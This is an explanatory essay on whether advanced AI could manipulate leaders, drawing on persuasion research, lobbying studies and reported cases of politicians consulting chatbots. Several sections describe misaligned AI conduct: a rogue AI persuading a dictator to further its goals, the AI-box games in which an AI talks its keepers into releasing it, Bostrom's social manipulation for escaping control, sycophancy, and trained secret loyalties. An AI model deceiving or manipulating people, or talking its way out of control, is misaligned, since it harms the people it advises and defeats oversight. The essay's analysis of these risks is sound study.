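# Could advanced AI control or manipulate investors, business leaders and world leaders?

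## What the claim says and where it came from

Some AI researchers fear that a highly capable AI system could steer the decisions of heads of government, ministers, chief executives and large investors. It might do so by arguing with them, misleading them, filtering what they read or threatening them. A person who controls the system could direct this influence. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might also seek a leader's help with those aims without anyone directing it.

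The worry focuses on powerful people because a few of their decisions have very large effects. One head of government can order a mobilisation, and one investment committee can decide whether a chip factory gets funded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots become as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would need humans to act for it in the physical world, and human industry to supply its electricity and hardware. The paper gives the example of an AI that persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. Leaders could also grant the AI more data centres or lighter regulation. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) likewise warns that manipulating a few key individuals could enable a catastrophe, especially when combined with cyber or biological capabilities.

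These arguments concern what would happen if the influence worked, not how often it would work. Targeting one person also has a drawback, because a message that sways one voter in fifty can decide a close election but has only a one-in-fifty chance of swaying a particular president.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Take a minister who must decide whether to license a large data centre, and who prepares with the help of an AI assistant.

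*Influence* is any effect on what she believes or does. If the assistant puts the licence first in a list of forty items, and she therefore deals with it while she is fresh, the assistant has influenced her without arguing for anything. *Persuasion* is influence that works through what she thinks, by giving reasons, information or appeals. For example, the assistant sets out the expected jobs and tax income, and she finds the case a good one. *Manipulation* bypasses or exploits her judgment, often without her knowledge. The assistant might falsely tell her that the rest of the cabinet already backs the licence, so that she signs because she does not want to stand alone. *Coercion* works by threat. If she receives a message saying that her private correspondence will reach the newspapers unless she signs, the threat gives her a reason to sign without changing her opinion of the data centre.

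Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) treat manipulation as a covert kind of persuasion and do not count coercion as persuasion. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on arguments that the other person can see and question. They concede that there may be no clear line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as the hard case. An assistant that gives the minister the true job figures but omits the equally true figures on water use has told her nothing false. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) instead emphasizes the exploitation of cognitive biases and mental shortcuts. On that definition, telling the minister that most of society would disapprove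 of her choice can count as manipulation even though nothing about the remark is hidden.

Definitions of persuasion written for humans usually require an intention to persuade, which is hard to apply to software. *Artificial Influence* (2023) drops this requirement and defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, Google asked him to check whether LaMDA, its conversational model, used discriminatory language. Over many conversations, Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient. Google had no wish to convince him of that, and his supervisor dismissed the idea.

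### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Such an effect can arise without a plan because of how chatbots produce text. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers have trained, often on hundreds of billions of words or more, to predict how a text continues. The program computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The text it continues includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents supplied and often instructions from the operator that the user never sees.

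Jones and Bergen trace persuasive output to three places in this process. The training text contains much advertising, rhetoric and argument, which the model learns to imitate. Developers then adjust the model by rewarding some answers over others, and they may reward persuasive ones, knowingly or not. Finally, the model's instructions and conversation can call for persuasion, as when an operator tells it to get someone to donate.

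The user's wording therefore affects the answer. A minister who asks why the licence is a good idea is likely to get a list of reasons in favour. *Artificial Influence* reproduces an example in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, was asked what cold weather tells us about global warming and called global warming a hoax. Training affects answers as much as wording does. The same paper reports that GPT-4's score on a test of truthful answering rose from about 29% to 59% after its developers tuned it on human feedback. But feedback can also make answers less truthful. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes warned that training on naive customer ratings tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers now call sycophancy. A developer could also train in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing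 to serve the user.

### A strong version and a moderate one

People who discuss AI's influence over powerful decision-makers often have two different claims in mind. The strong version says that a sufficiently advanced AI could get almost anyone to do almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, made this claim in 2002, saying that a mind beyond the human level could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

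The moderate version is that an AI could shift particular decisions often enough to matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that first earns a person's trust. Later, when that person is choosing between two actions, the AI nudges them towards the one that suits its plan, which doesn't require them to act against a settled conviction.

To support the strong version, a study would have to show that most of the people tested did several kinds of things they had firmly resolved not to do, with real harm to their own interests, after being warned what the AI was trying to achieve. A high rate of refusal would count against the strong version, but only weakly if the AI was no better than a human at persuading. This makes the strong version hard to refute with any system that people can test, which is a reason to be cautious about it and not evidence that it is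 true.

The moderate version can be tested with ordinary experiments. Researchers can randomly assign some people to get the AI's advice, compare their choices with those of people who don't, and check whether the difference lasts and carries over into action. Even small differences matter. If an official makes 200 close decisions a year, and an adviser raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 55%, ten decisions a year would go the other way. The official would be unlikely to notice, and so would an auditor, because by the usual statistical standards it takes roughly 1,500 decisions with the adviser and as many without to detect a shift of that size reliably. The moderate version can therefore be true of a particular official without showing in their record. The evidence for it has to come mostly from experiments on many people, and applying the results to a particular official requires a separate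 argument.

Superpersuasion, the ability to persuade far better than the best human persuaders, falls between the two versions. A superpersuasive system might still fail to persuade most people on the matters they care about most, and the moderate version does not require superpersuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that human persuaders are limited largely by the time they can spend with each person, so AI systems with merely human skill could have a large effect on people who talk to them every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further and compares the AI to an adviser whom it is in one's interest to trust, rather than to a salesman.

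### The AI-box experiments

The best-known illustration of the strong version is a game. Around the turn of the century, people who discussed future AI often proposed keeping it "in a box", meaning on sealed hardware with a single text channel to its makers, who would release it once they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would talk its makers into letting it out. Others replied that they could always say no, and he offered to test this by playing the AI himself.

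Two players, one acting as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Only the gatekeeper could release the AI, and he was allowed to begin fully determined to refuse. If he held out, Yudkowsky paid him. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20, and both let him out.

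After the second game he wrote down the protocol he says he followed in both. The player acting as the AI may lie and use any argument, but may not offer bribes or make threats outside the game. The gatekeeper must decide to release the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

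Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played after people had begun to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. All he disclosed about his method was that it involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

The games do show that a firm resolution is not a complete defence. Russell and McFadzean had maintained that no words could move them, but Yudkowsky persuaded them both. He did so without being a superintelligence and with only hours to work, while a real AI might have months. In the essay, he concludes that failing to think of a convincing argument does not mean that none exists.

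The games are too few to establish a success rate. Three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample of humanity. They were far from random, since all of them were interested in the subject, and by Yudkowsky's account the last three, who played for high stakes, were more curious than convinced that they would hold out. Two of those three held out. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which the gatekeeper released the AI, but it is no better as evidence, because the players had not registered the game in advance and also kept its contents secret.

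The games' biggest weakness as evidence is their secrecy. Yudkowsky explained in a July 2002 email that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing themselves safe. That reason is understandable, but without transcripts outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers yielded to an argument that would work on a real guard or to something that only makes sense in a game. Releasing an imaginary AI cost the first two gatekeepers only the $10 and $20 they would have won by refusing. The one who yielded in the later games, when people were offering stakes in the thousands, had more money to lose, but releasing the AI still posed no real danger. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

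The rule that matters most for the question of leaders is that the gatekeeper had to decide alone, and could neither consult friends nor insist that the AI convince a committee. Presidents and chief executives usually have staff, colleagues and lawyers, and can take a week to think. Yudkowsky listed variants with several gatekeepers, including one in which the AI may speak to each of them in secret and they may report to one another. That variant is much closer to a cabinet or a board, but he said he did not have time to run it.

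### Bostrom, Barnes and Altman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as part of a general account of how an AI might take control of the world. He listed six "superpowers" that would help it do so, including hacking, strategy and *social manipulation*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, the uses of social manipulation would include escaping human control, winning support and encouraging courses of action that the AI favours. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can muster together. His list describes what such abilities would be useful for, but doesn't measure how close any system is to having them. His account also depends heavily on the assumption that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. The computer scientist Ernest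 Davis disputed this assumption in a review quoted in the summary, arguing that a supercomputer might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no comparable mastery.

Barnes moved the discussion from a lone superintelligence to products that companies might sell. She also defined success, which earlier writers had mostly not done. An AI is "highly competent" at persuasion, in her sense, if about half of people trust it above their other sources for the next few days after talking to it for as long as they want. These people know that the AI may be lying and may show them faked evidence. This is the closest she comes to the strong version, and it still falls well short of being able to make people do whatever the AI wants. Her "moderately competent" forms fit the moderate version. One is a companion that after some months sways its user's opinions about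 as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user turns to it on questions where they can't check the answer, and lets it filter the news.

She then estimated the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% for each of the moderate forms, and called these "very made-up numbers".

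The reasons behind the numbers have held up better than the numbers themselves. The argument for powerful AI persuasion is that machine learning suits the task, because feedback is quick and cheap. She calculated that at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who report their opinions afterwards. The argument against is that humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them, so easy methods of manipulation should be rare. Deliberate attempts to find extreme methods, such as the American MKUltra programme, had little success. Political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Most of these doubts concern short encounters with strangers and apply much less to an assistant that people use every day.

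Barnes was thinking of ideologies and propaganda in society at large, and hardly of individual leaders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites her in that context and adds that AI could also improve people's reasoning through fact-checking and forecasting. A good AI assistant may therefore make a minister harder to fool.

The idea reached a much larger audience on October 25, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". A copy of the post in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* shows 3.7 million views. Altman gave no argument in the post, but Barnes had already argued that a system can learn to persuade within a conversation of minutes or hours, whereas long-range planning is much harder to train. If Altman is right about the order,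 precautions that wait for superhuman general intelligence will come too late to guard against superhuman persuasion. The post is weak evidence, because it records the expectation of a well-informed man whose company sells the technology. Controlled experiments on persuasion are a better guide.

Two years later Altman described a different worry in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025. He said he thought a lot about a model that talks with the whole world, learns from it continually and "subtly convinces you of something", without anyone intending it. The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, answered that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. But Altman was describing a gradual influence that users would never recognise as an argument, whereas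 the people Cowen argues with know that he is arguing.

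## How AI influence differs from lobbying and ordinary persuasion

Powerful people already deal with a large industry of professional persuaders, which is the baseline for any claim about AI influence. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, put federal lobbying in the United States at $4 billion and counted about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. Much of the evidence on how lobbying works comes from the US Congress, where lobbyists must file public reports. This evidence applies to chief executives and large investors only by analogy.

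### Access, free labour and contacts

A lobbyist first needs some of the decision-maker's time. Records of who met whom can't prove that campaign donations buy that time, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. About a dozen local CREDO members were ready to attend each meeting, and all of them had given money to political campaigns. The email called them "local campaign donors" for a third of the offices, picked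 at random, and "local constituents" for the rest. The requests were otherwise identical.

The representative or the chief of staff agreed to meet 12.5% of the "donor" groups but only 2.4% of the "constituent" groups. With legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. The donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting with anyone (48.4% against 43.3%), and chance could easily account for that gap. The word "donors" therefore made a difference mainly to how senior a person the groups met. The 12.5% is eight offices out of 64 and the 2.4% is three out of 127, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

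The study also leaves open what a meeting achieves. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the House never voted on it. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, ran a field experiment with freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. The two results are compatible, since a clerk can answer a records request without taking up the mayor's time.

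*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the fact that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them and seldom approach the undecided. This is hard to explain if lobbyists use their meetings to change minds. Vote-buying doesn't explain it well either. One study discussed in the paper implies that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by about $180, which seems too small a sum.

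Their own explanation is a mathematical model, which they support with earlier research but do not test in an experiment. A legislator wants progress on many issues but has limited staff time, so working on one issue leaves less time for the others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and offer free help with those, such as policy analysis, draft amendments, speeches and estimates of how members will vote. Suppose an office spends a fifth of its time on clean air, and a lobbyist's research saves it ten hours. In the model, the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, so only two of the ten hours go to clean air. The lobbyist gains more from what Hall and Deardorff call a matching grant, which is help the office can use only by putting its own staff on the issue. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the office spends, the same progress on clean air takes half as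 much of the office's time, and moving staff to it from other issues becomes attractive.

On this account, lobbying can change what a legislator works on without changing her opinions. It also explains why research groups with no money to give get a hearing, because their work is useful. AI assistants give legislators' offices the same kind of help, with summaries, analysis and drafts. Lobbyists give this help to their allies, and in this model of lobbying it would be wasted on anyone else. But opponents and undecided legislators use AI assistants too, so any slant in an assistant's work would also reach the people lobbyists usually leave alone.

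Clients seem to value a lobbyist's contacts more than expertise. Bertrand and colleagues counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had personally donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, concerned a single issue. For similar work, clients paid 3% to 5% more when the team included a relevant specialist, and 8% to 10% more when it included someone with a relevant connection, which is roughly $5,000 to $6,300 on an average lobbying report of $63,200. Lobbyists also tended to follow their politicians to new issues. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists became more likely to take up defence.

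Expertise still mattered. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 17% of the non-specialists belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 26% of the specialists, which suggests that politicians will listen to an opponent who knows the subject. But donations are a rough measure of friendship, and prices reflect what clients think is worth buying, which may differ from what changes a law. To explain why clients pay more for contacts than for expertise, Bertrand and colleagues quote John Boehner, then a Republican congressman, who said in 2006 that without long-standing personal relationships, members of Congress could not tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones.

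### Who the AI assistant resembles

The table compares typical cases. The AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that a decision-maker uses for reading, drafting and advice.

| | Lobbyist | Human adviser | Advertisement | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the interest disclosed? | Usually. The client and its aims are public. | Partly. The employer is known, private ambitions may not be. | Usually, though some sponsors hide behind front groups. | The supplier is known. Users cannot see what leanings training or hidden instructions have produced. |
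| Is the exchange private? | Mostly. Public filings show the client and the issue. | Yes | No, although targeting can narrow the audience. | Usually, though the supplier may keep a log. |
| What does one more hour cost? | A professional's fee | A share of a salary | The price of more space or airtime | A small fraction of a professional's fee |
| How many decision-makers at once? | One or a few | One or a few | Any number, with one message | Any number, with a separate conversation for each |
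| Does a rival get a hearing? | Often, though access is unequal. | If the decision-maker consults others | Yes. Rivals can see it and reply. | If the user asks for the other side, or the assistant offers it |
| Who answers for a falsehood? | The lobbyist, who can lose all access | The adviser, who can lose the job | The advertiser | Often unclear: the developer, the supplier or the user who relied on it |

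Legislators can accept a lobbyist's help fairly safely because they know which side the lobbyist is on. Hall and Deardorff point out that most groups state their positions publicly in testimony, reports and press releases, and that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress. The US also has a lobbying register, which Bertrand and colleagues describe as covering people who spend more than 20% of their working time on paid lobbying and make more than one contact with a politician in a quarter. A chatbot answering a legislator's question does not fit that description.

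The closest human counterpart to an AI assistant is the adviser. Both work in private at the decision-maker's request, and both may be the only one consulted on a minor question. Leaders have always had some advisers who were flattering, lazy or disloyal. But human advisers have a past that others can investigate and colleagues who watch them, and they can be in only one place at a time.

### Lobbying with machine-written messages

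AI-assisted lobbying falls between traditional lobbying and AI influence. A human client with an ordinary aim uses software to do work that people used to do, often writing to officials in the name of the public.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received 21.7 million public comments on its rules for internet providers. One campaign produced more than 8 million of them, and a single student used a script to produce another 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique. A language model can word every message differently, which removes that clue.

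In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner summarise their experiment testing whether officials would notice that AI had written a message. In 2020 they asked students to write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, trained GPT-3 on the letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They measured how often the legislators' offices replied, reasoning that a busy politician would not answer an obviously robotic message.

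The two reply rates differed by only 2% overall and were virtually identical on gun control and health. The machine-written emails drew slightly more replies on education, though the difference was not statistically significant, and about 4% fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some legislators caught mistakes, such as an email from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3 and make fewer such slips, but officials are also likely to be more suspicious than they were in 2020.

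The experiment shows that machine-written emails can get replies just as human-written ones do, but it did not measure whether they changed a legislator's mind or vote. An office that answers all its mail with a standard letter would reply to both kinds, whether or not anyone there was fooled. Kreps made a more modest case for the importance of such emails in The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, citing research showing that letters and emails help to set the agenda.

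A dispute over gas heaters in southern California seemed to supply the missing evidence of an effect on policy. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air for more than 17 million people, had proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and rising sales targets for electric ones. More than 20,000 emails arrived opposing the rules, and in June 2025 the board rejected them by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times broke the story in February 2026 in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026), which traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a consultant and partner in a lobbying firm, had hired CiviClick. The firm's clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the local gas utility.

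The number of emails and CiviClick's part in sending them are well established, but much of the rest is not. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. That proportion is alarming, but five people are too few to represent 20,000, and the district drew no conclusion about the whole batch. Staff also found several messages sent from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and one that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule the district itself had written.

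It isn't certain that AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using AI in this campaign, and the Los Angeles Times changed its headline from "AI-generated" to "AI-powered platform". A campaigner at the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. No authority had opened a formal investigation when she wrote.

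The claim that the emails changed the outcome rests mainly on two sources. Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which normally gets only a handful of comments on an item. Klink said they made "a massive difference", but in a sponsored article about a service he had bought. An early version of the newspaper's report, syndicated as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, includes several other possible explanations. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, objected to the cost for households.

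The gas company had also done ordinary lobbying under its own name. In SoCalGas' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), a letter sent eight months before the vote, it told the board that the rules would place significant burdens on consumers. Two members voting the other way would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has separated the emails' effect from other influences on the vote. An opinion piece by a Los Angeles Times contributor, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), goes beyond the evidence in saying that the emails "seemingly worked".

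Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also denied sending emails that opposed local clean-air rules, and two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to constituents who turned out to know nothing about the messages sent in their names. The clearest wrong in all these cases is using real people's names without their consent, which requires only a list of names and addresses.

The larger effect of machine-written mail may be that officials stop trusting any mail. A letter used to show that someone cared enough to write it, and Kreps and Kriner expect letters to become a weaker sign of that. They suggest that legislators rely more on polls and public meetings. If legislators don't, people who can get a private meeting will gain influence at the expense of those who can only write.

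### When the lobbyist is an AI company

Companies that build AI also lobby. They can hire well-connected people, offer officials analysis and propose wording for the laws that will govern them. This is ordinary lobbying, however much they spend on it, because the official knows who is talking and what the company sells, critics can ask for their own meeting, and the company's lobbyists are subject to the same registration rules as anyone else's. If a minister weakens a safety rule after dinner with an AI executive, the influence came from the executive. If such a story would still make sense with an oil company in place of the AI company, no AI system had a part in the influence.

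An AI company's lobbying budget matters because successful lobbying could weaken the rules meant to make its systems safe. The size of that budget is not evidence that the systems can manipulate anyone.

The boundary is harder to draw when a company gives a government free use of its assistant. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, this is a subsidy of staff work, but it covers everything the office does instead of one issue. It remains ordinary lobbying as long as the company only hopes for goodwill. If the company also altered the assistant's answers in its own favor, it could influence an official without any contact from a lobbyist or any record in the lobbying register.

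### Is anything new except the price?

A sceptic could argue that AI only makes old methods of influence cheaper, since almost everything described so far has a precedent. Courtiers flattered kings, and companies paid for fake grassroots campaigns long before chatbots. Bertrand and colleagues cite a news report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements of more than a dozen lawmakers in the 2009 House debate on health care.

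AI-assisted lobbying differs from ordinary lobbying largely in degree. The client, the aim and the official are the same, and AI changes only the speed, volume and tailoring of the messages. But a large enough fall in the price of persuasion can change what people do. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a ruling group that needs the support of half the public to pass a policy. Shifting opinion costs money, and each further step costs more than the last. The group pays only if the policy is worth more to it than the shift in opinion costs.

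Suppose, for example, that the policy is worth $1 million to the group, and that shifting support costs $10,000 times the square of the shift in percentage points. The group will then pay for a shift of up to 10 points. If support is at 35%, it needs 15 points to reach 50%, which would cost $2.25 million, so it gives up. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter and nothing else changes, the same 15 points cost $562,500 and the group goes ahead.

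Kunievsky's model is about elites shaping public opinion and contains no data on AI influencing elites. Its reasoning partly carries over, because cheaper influence makes it worthwhile to fight over small decisions that would never have justified a lobbyist's fee, such as a planning permit or a clause in a procurement contract. It carries over less well to a minister's attention, because cheaper messages don't give her more time to read them and her office can respond by ignoring them.

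An AI assistant that decision-makers consult directly differs from lobbying in more than price. One difference is that it can talk privately with a hundred officials at the same time, which no human adviser could do for any amount of money.

Suppose a hundred officials each face a close decision, and each has an adviser whose personal leaning raises or lowers the chance of a yes by five percentage points. If the leanings are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total number of yes decisions typically shifts by about half a decision. If all hundred officials use one AI assistant with a constant leaning of the same size, about five decisions shift in the same direction. The real difference would be smaller, though not zero, because advisers from the same universities share some leanings, an assistant's answers vary with the question, and officials may use competing products.

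The other difference is that an AI may influence people without anyone directing it. Lobbyists have clients and slanted advertisements have sponsors, but an assistant may sway someone on nobody's behalf, as in Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA. Human advisers also sway people without meaning to, but their colleagues can learn their biases over the years, and an adviser who gives false advice could lose their career. The threat of ruin keeps most lobbyists honest, but it can't deter software. It can deter only the developer, and only if someone notices the false advice and traces it back to the assistant.

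## Tracing an AI system's part in a decision

To find out whether an AI system shaped a decision, one can follow the decision from beginning to end and mark each point where AI was involved. In the example of the minister and the data-centre licence, the decision starts with a question, such as whether to license the site at all or only how large it may be. Officials collect information, summarise it and draw up options. The minister chooses one, and her office then defends the choice and monitors the results. Real decisions skip stages and return to earlier ones, but most leave a trace at several stages.

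| Stage | How AI can enter | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Software sorts her inbox and puts the licence first, or she asks a chatbot what needs her attention. | The inbox in its original order, her chat history |
| Information | Officials research with a chatbot, or a news feed selects what she reads. | Staff chat logs, the articles the feed left out |
| Summary | A chatbot condenses the objections into one page. | The full objections, read beside the page |
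| Options | A chatbot drafts the list of choices. | Earlier drafts, with any options that dropped out |
| Choice | She asks a chatbot which option is best. | Her written view before and after the chat |
| Follow-up | A chatbot drafts her public defence or judges whether the decision worked. | The dates of the chat and of the decision |

An AI system can affect a minister's decision even if she never uses one herself. If an official pastes 200 pages of objections to a licence into an assistant and copies the answer into a memo, the minister reads the assistant's summary under the official's name, and she could honestly tell a journalist that she hadn't used AI on the licence.

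Comparing the dates of a chat and a decision can rule out the chat as a cause, even when its contents can't. If a minister signed an agreement before the chat took place, the chat can't have caused her to sign, however one-sided it was. If she signed afterward, the chat could have caused it, but so could other things she read or heard that week.

Use, influence and manipulation each require different evidence. Use is the easiest to prove, because a log, a witness or a stray line of chatbot text in a document is enough. To prove that an AI assistant influenced a minister's decision, an investigator has to compare what she did with what she would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Investigators usually rely instead on a note of her view from before she consulted the assistant, a change of plan soon afterwards, or colleagues who heard her give the assistant's argument as her reason.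 To prove manipulation, they must also show that the assistant's answer was deceptive or exploited a weakness in her judgment, and that this persuaded her. An assistant that changes her mind with a true and relevant fact has influenced her without manipulating her.

### Known uses in politics, defence and business

Some politicians have described their use of AI, and mistakes have exposed other cases. Han (2026) gives several American examples in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told the Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. He may be doing this months before any vote. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had to defend her staff's use of AI after the summary of an amendment to a defence bill went out with text from Claude,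 Anthropic's chatbot, still in it. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but wouldn't say how.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said before he took office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. His office, however, restricts generative AI in internal work for fear of leaks, though it reportedly lets a few teams use it under conditions such as limits on uploading documents, according to the Seoul daily Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*.

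Defence ministries often use AI at stages of a decision that the leader never sees. Pentagon officials have said that the military used a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to help deploy forces and select targets in the war with Iran, according to Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro*.

One military case shows an AI system's effect unusually clearly. It appears in a letter to Trump from two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026). According to the letter, which relies on a CNN report, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a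 chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If CNN's sources are right, the chatbot's error passed from the information stage into a summary and then into preparations for action. The chatbot influenced those preparations, but nothing in the account suggests manipulation. A wrong answer that the report's author didn't check is enough to explain what happened.

The letter also cites a Bloomberg report that overreliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 123 children. That claim is harder to establish because an investigator would have to know which target the planners would have chosen without the software.

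Outsiders find it harder to trace decisions made by company boards and investment committees than those made by governments. Boards and committees meet in private, and a director who pastes the board papers into an AI assistant before a vote may tell nobody. The stages are much the same, except that board papers replace ministerial memos and a valuation often replaces a policy. But usually only the company has the drafts and logs needed to work out what the AI contributed.

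### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

The most prominent claim about a leader and a chatbot concerns the American raid on Venezuela. Cortellessa (2026) reported in *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME profile published on October 1, that Trump and Musk had met privately in the Oval Office in December 2025. An official who was present said that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and that he also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on January 3, 2026, and crowds celebrated in the streets.

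The account of the conversation rests on one unnamed official. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that the profile included no response about it from the White House, Musk or xAI. Nobody has published the chat. Other outlets repeated the story widely, but that doesn't corroborate it, and the congressmen's letter also relies on TIME and on a TechCrunch article about TIME's report. Still, the official claims to have been in the room, and Trump has said that he uses AI, so the conversation seems probable, though unproven.

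It is unclear whether Grok affected the decision to seize Maduro. TIME did not report that Grok recommended the capture. As Mediafax points out, Trump asked the chatbot about the public's reaction, not about giving a military order. Some headlines nevertheless treated the influence as a fact, including The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* and Truthout's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela*. In their letter, Raskin and Garcia also say that Trump sought Grok's advice on the operation, although TIME described a request for a prediction.

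A good deal of evidence also suggests that Trump was moving towards the operation anyway. By December, the United States was already striking Venezuelan boats, had designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation and was preparing for what might follow his removal. The question itself suggests that Trump was already considering a capture. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* says no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* cites Euronews as saying that the reporting raises the question of influence but doesn't answer it.

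Grok could still have influenced the decision. If Trump had most of a plan but feared that Venezuelans would be hostile, Grok's answer might have reassured him enough to tip a close decision. To show that it did, an investigator would need some sign that he was less worried about their reaction after the meeting than before it, or that he cited the answer to advisers who opposed the raid. The investigator would also want to know what the intelligence agencies had told him, because if their briefings already predicted celebrations, Grok added little beyond a second opinion.

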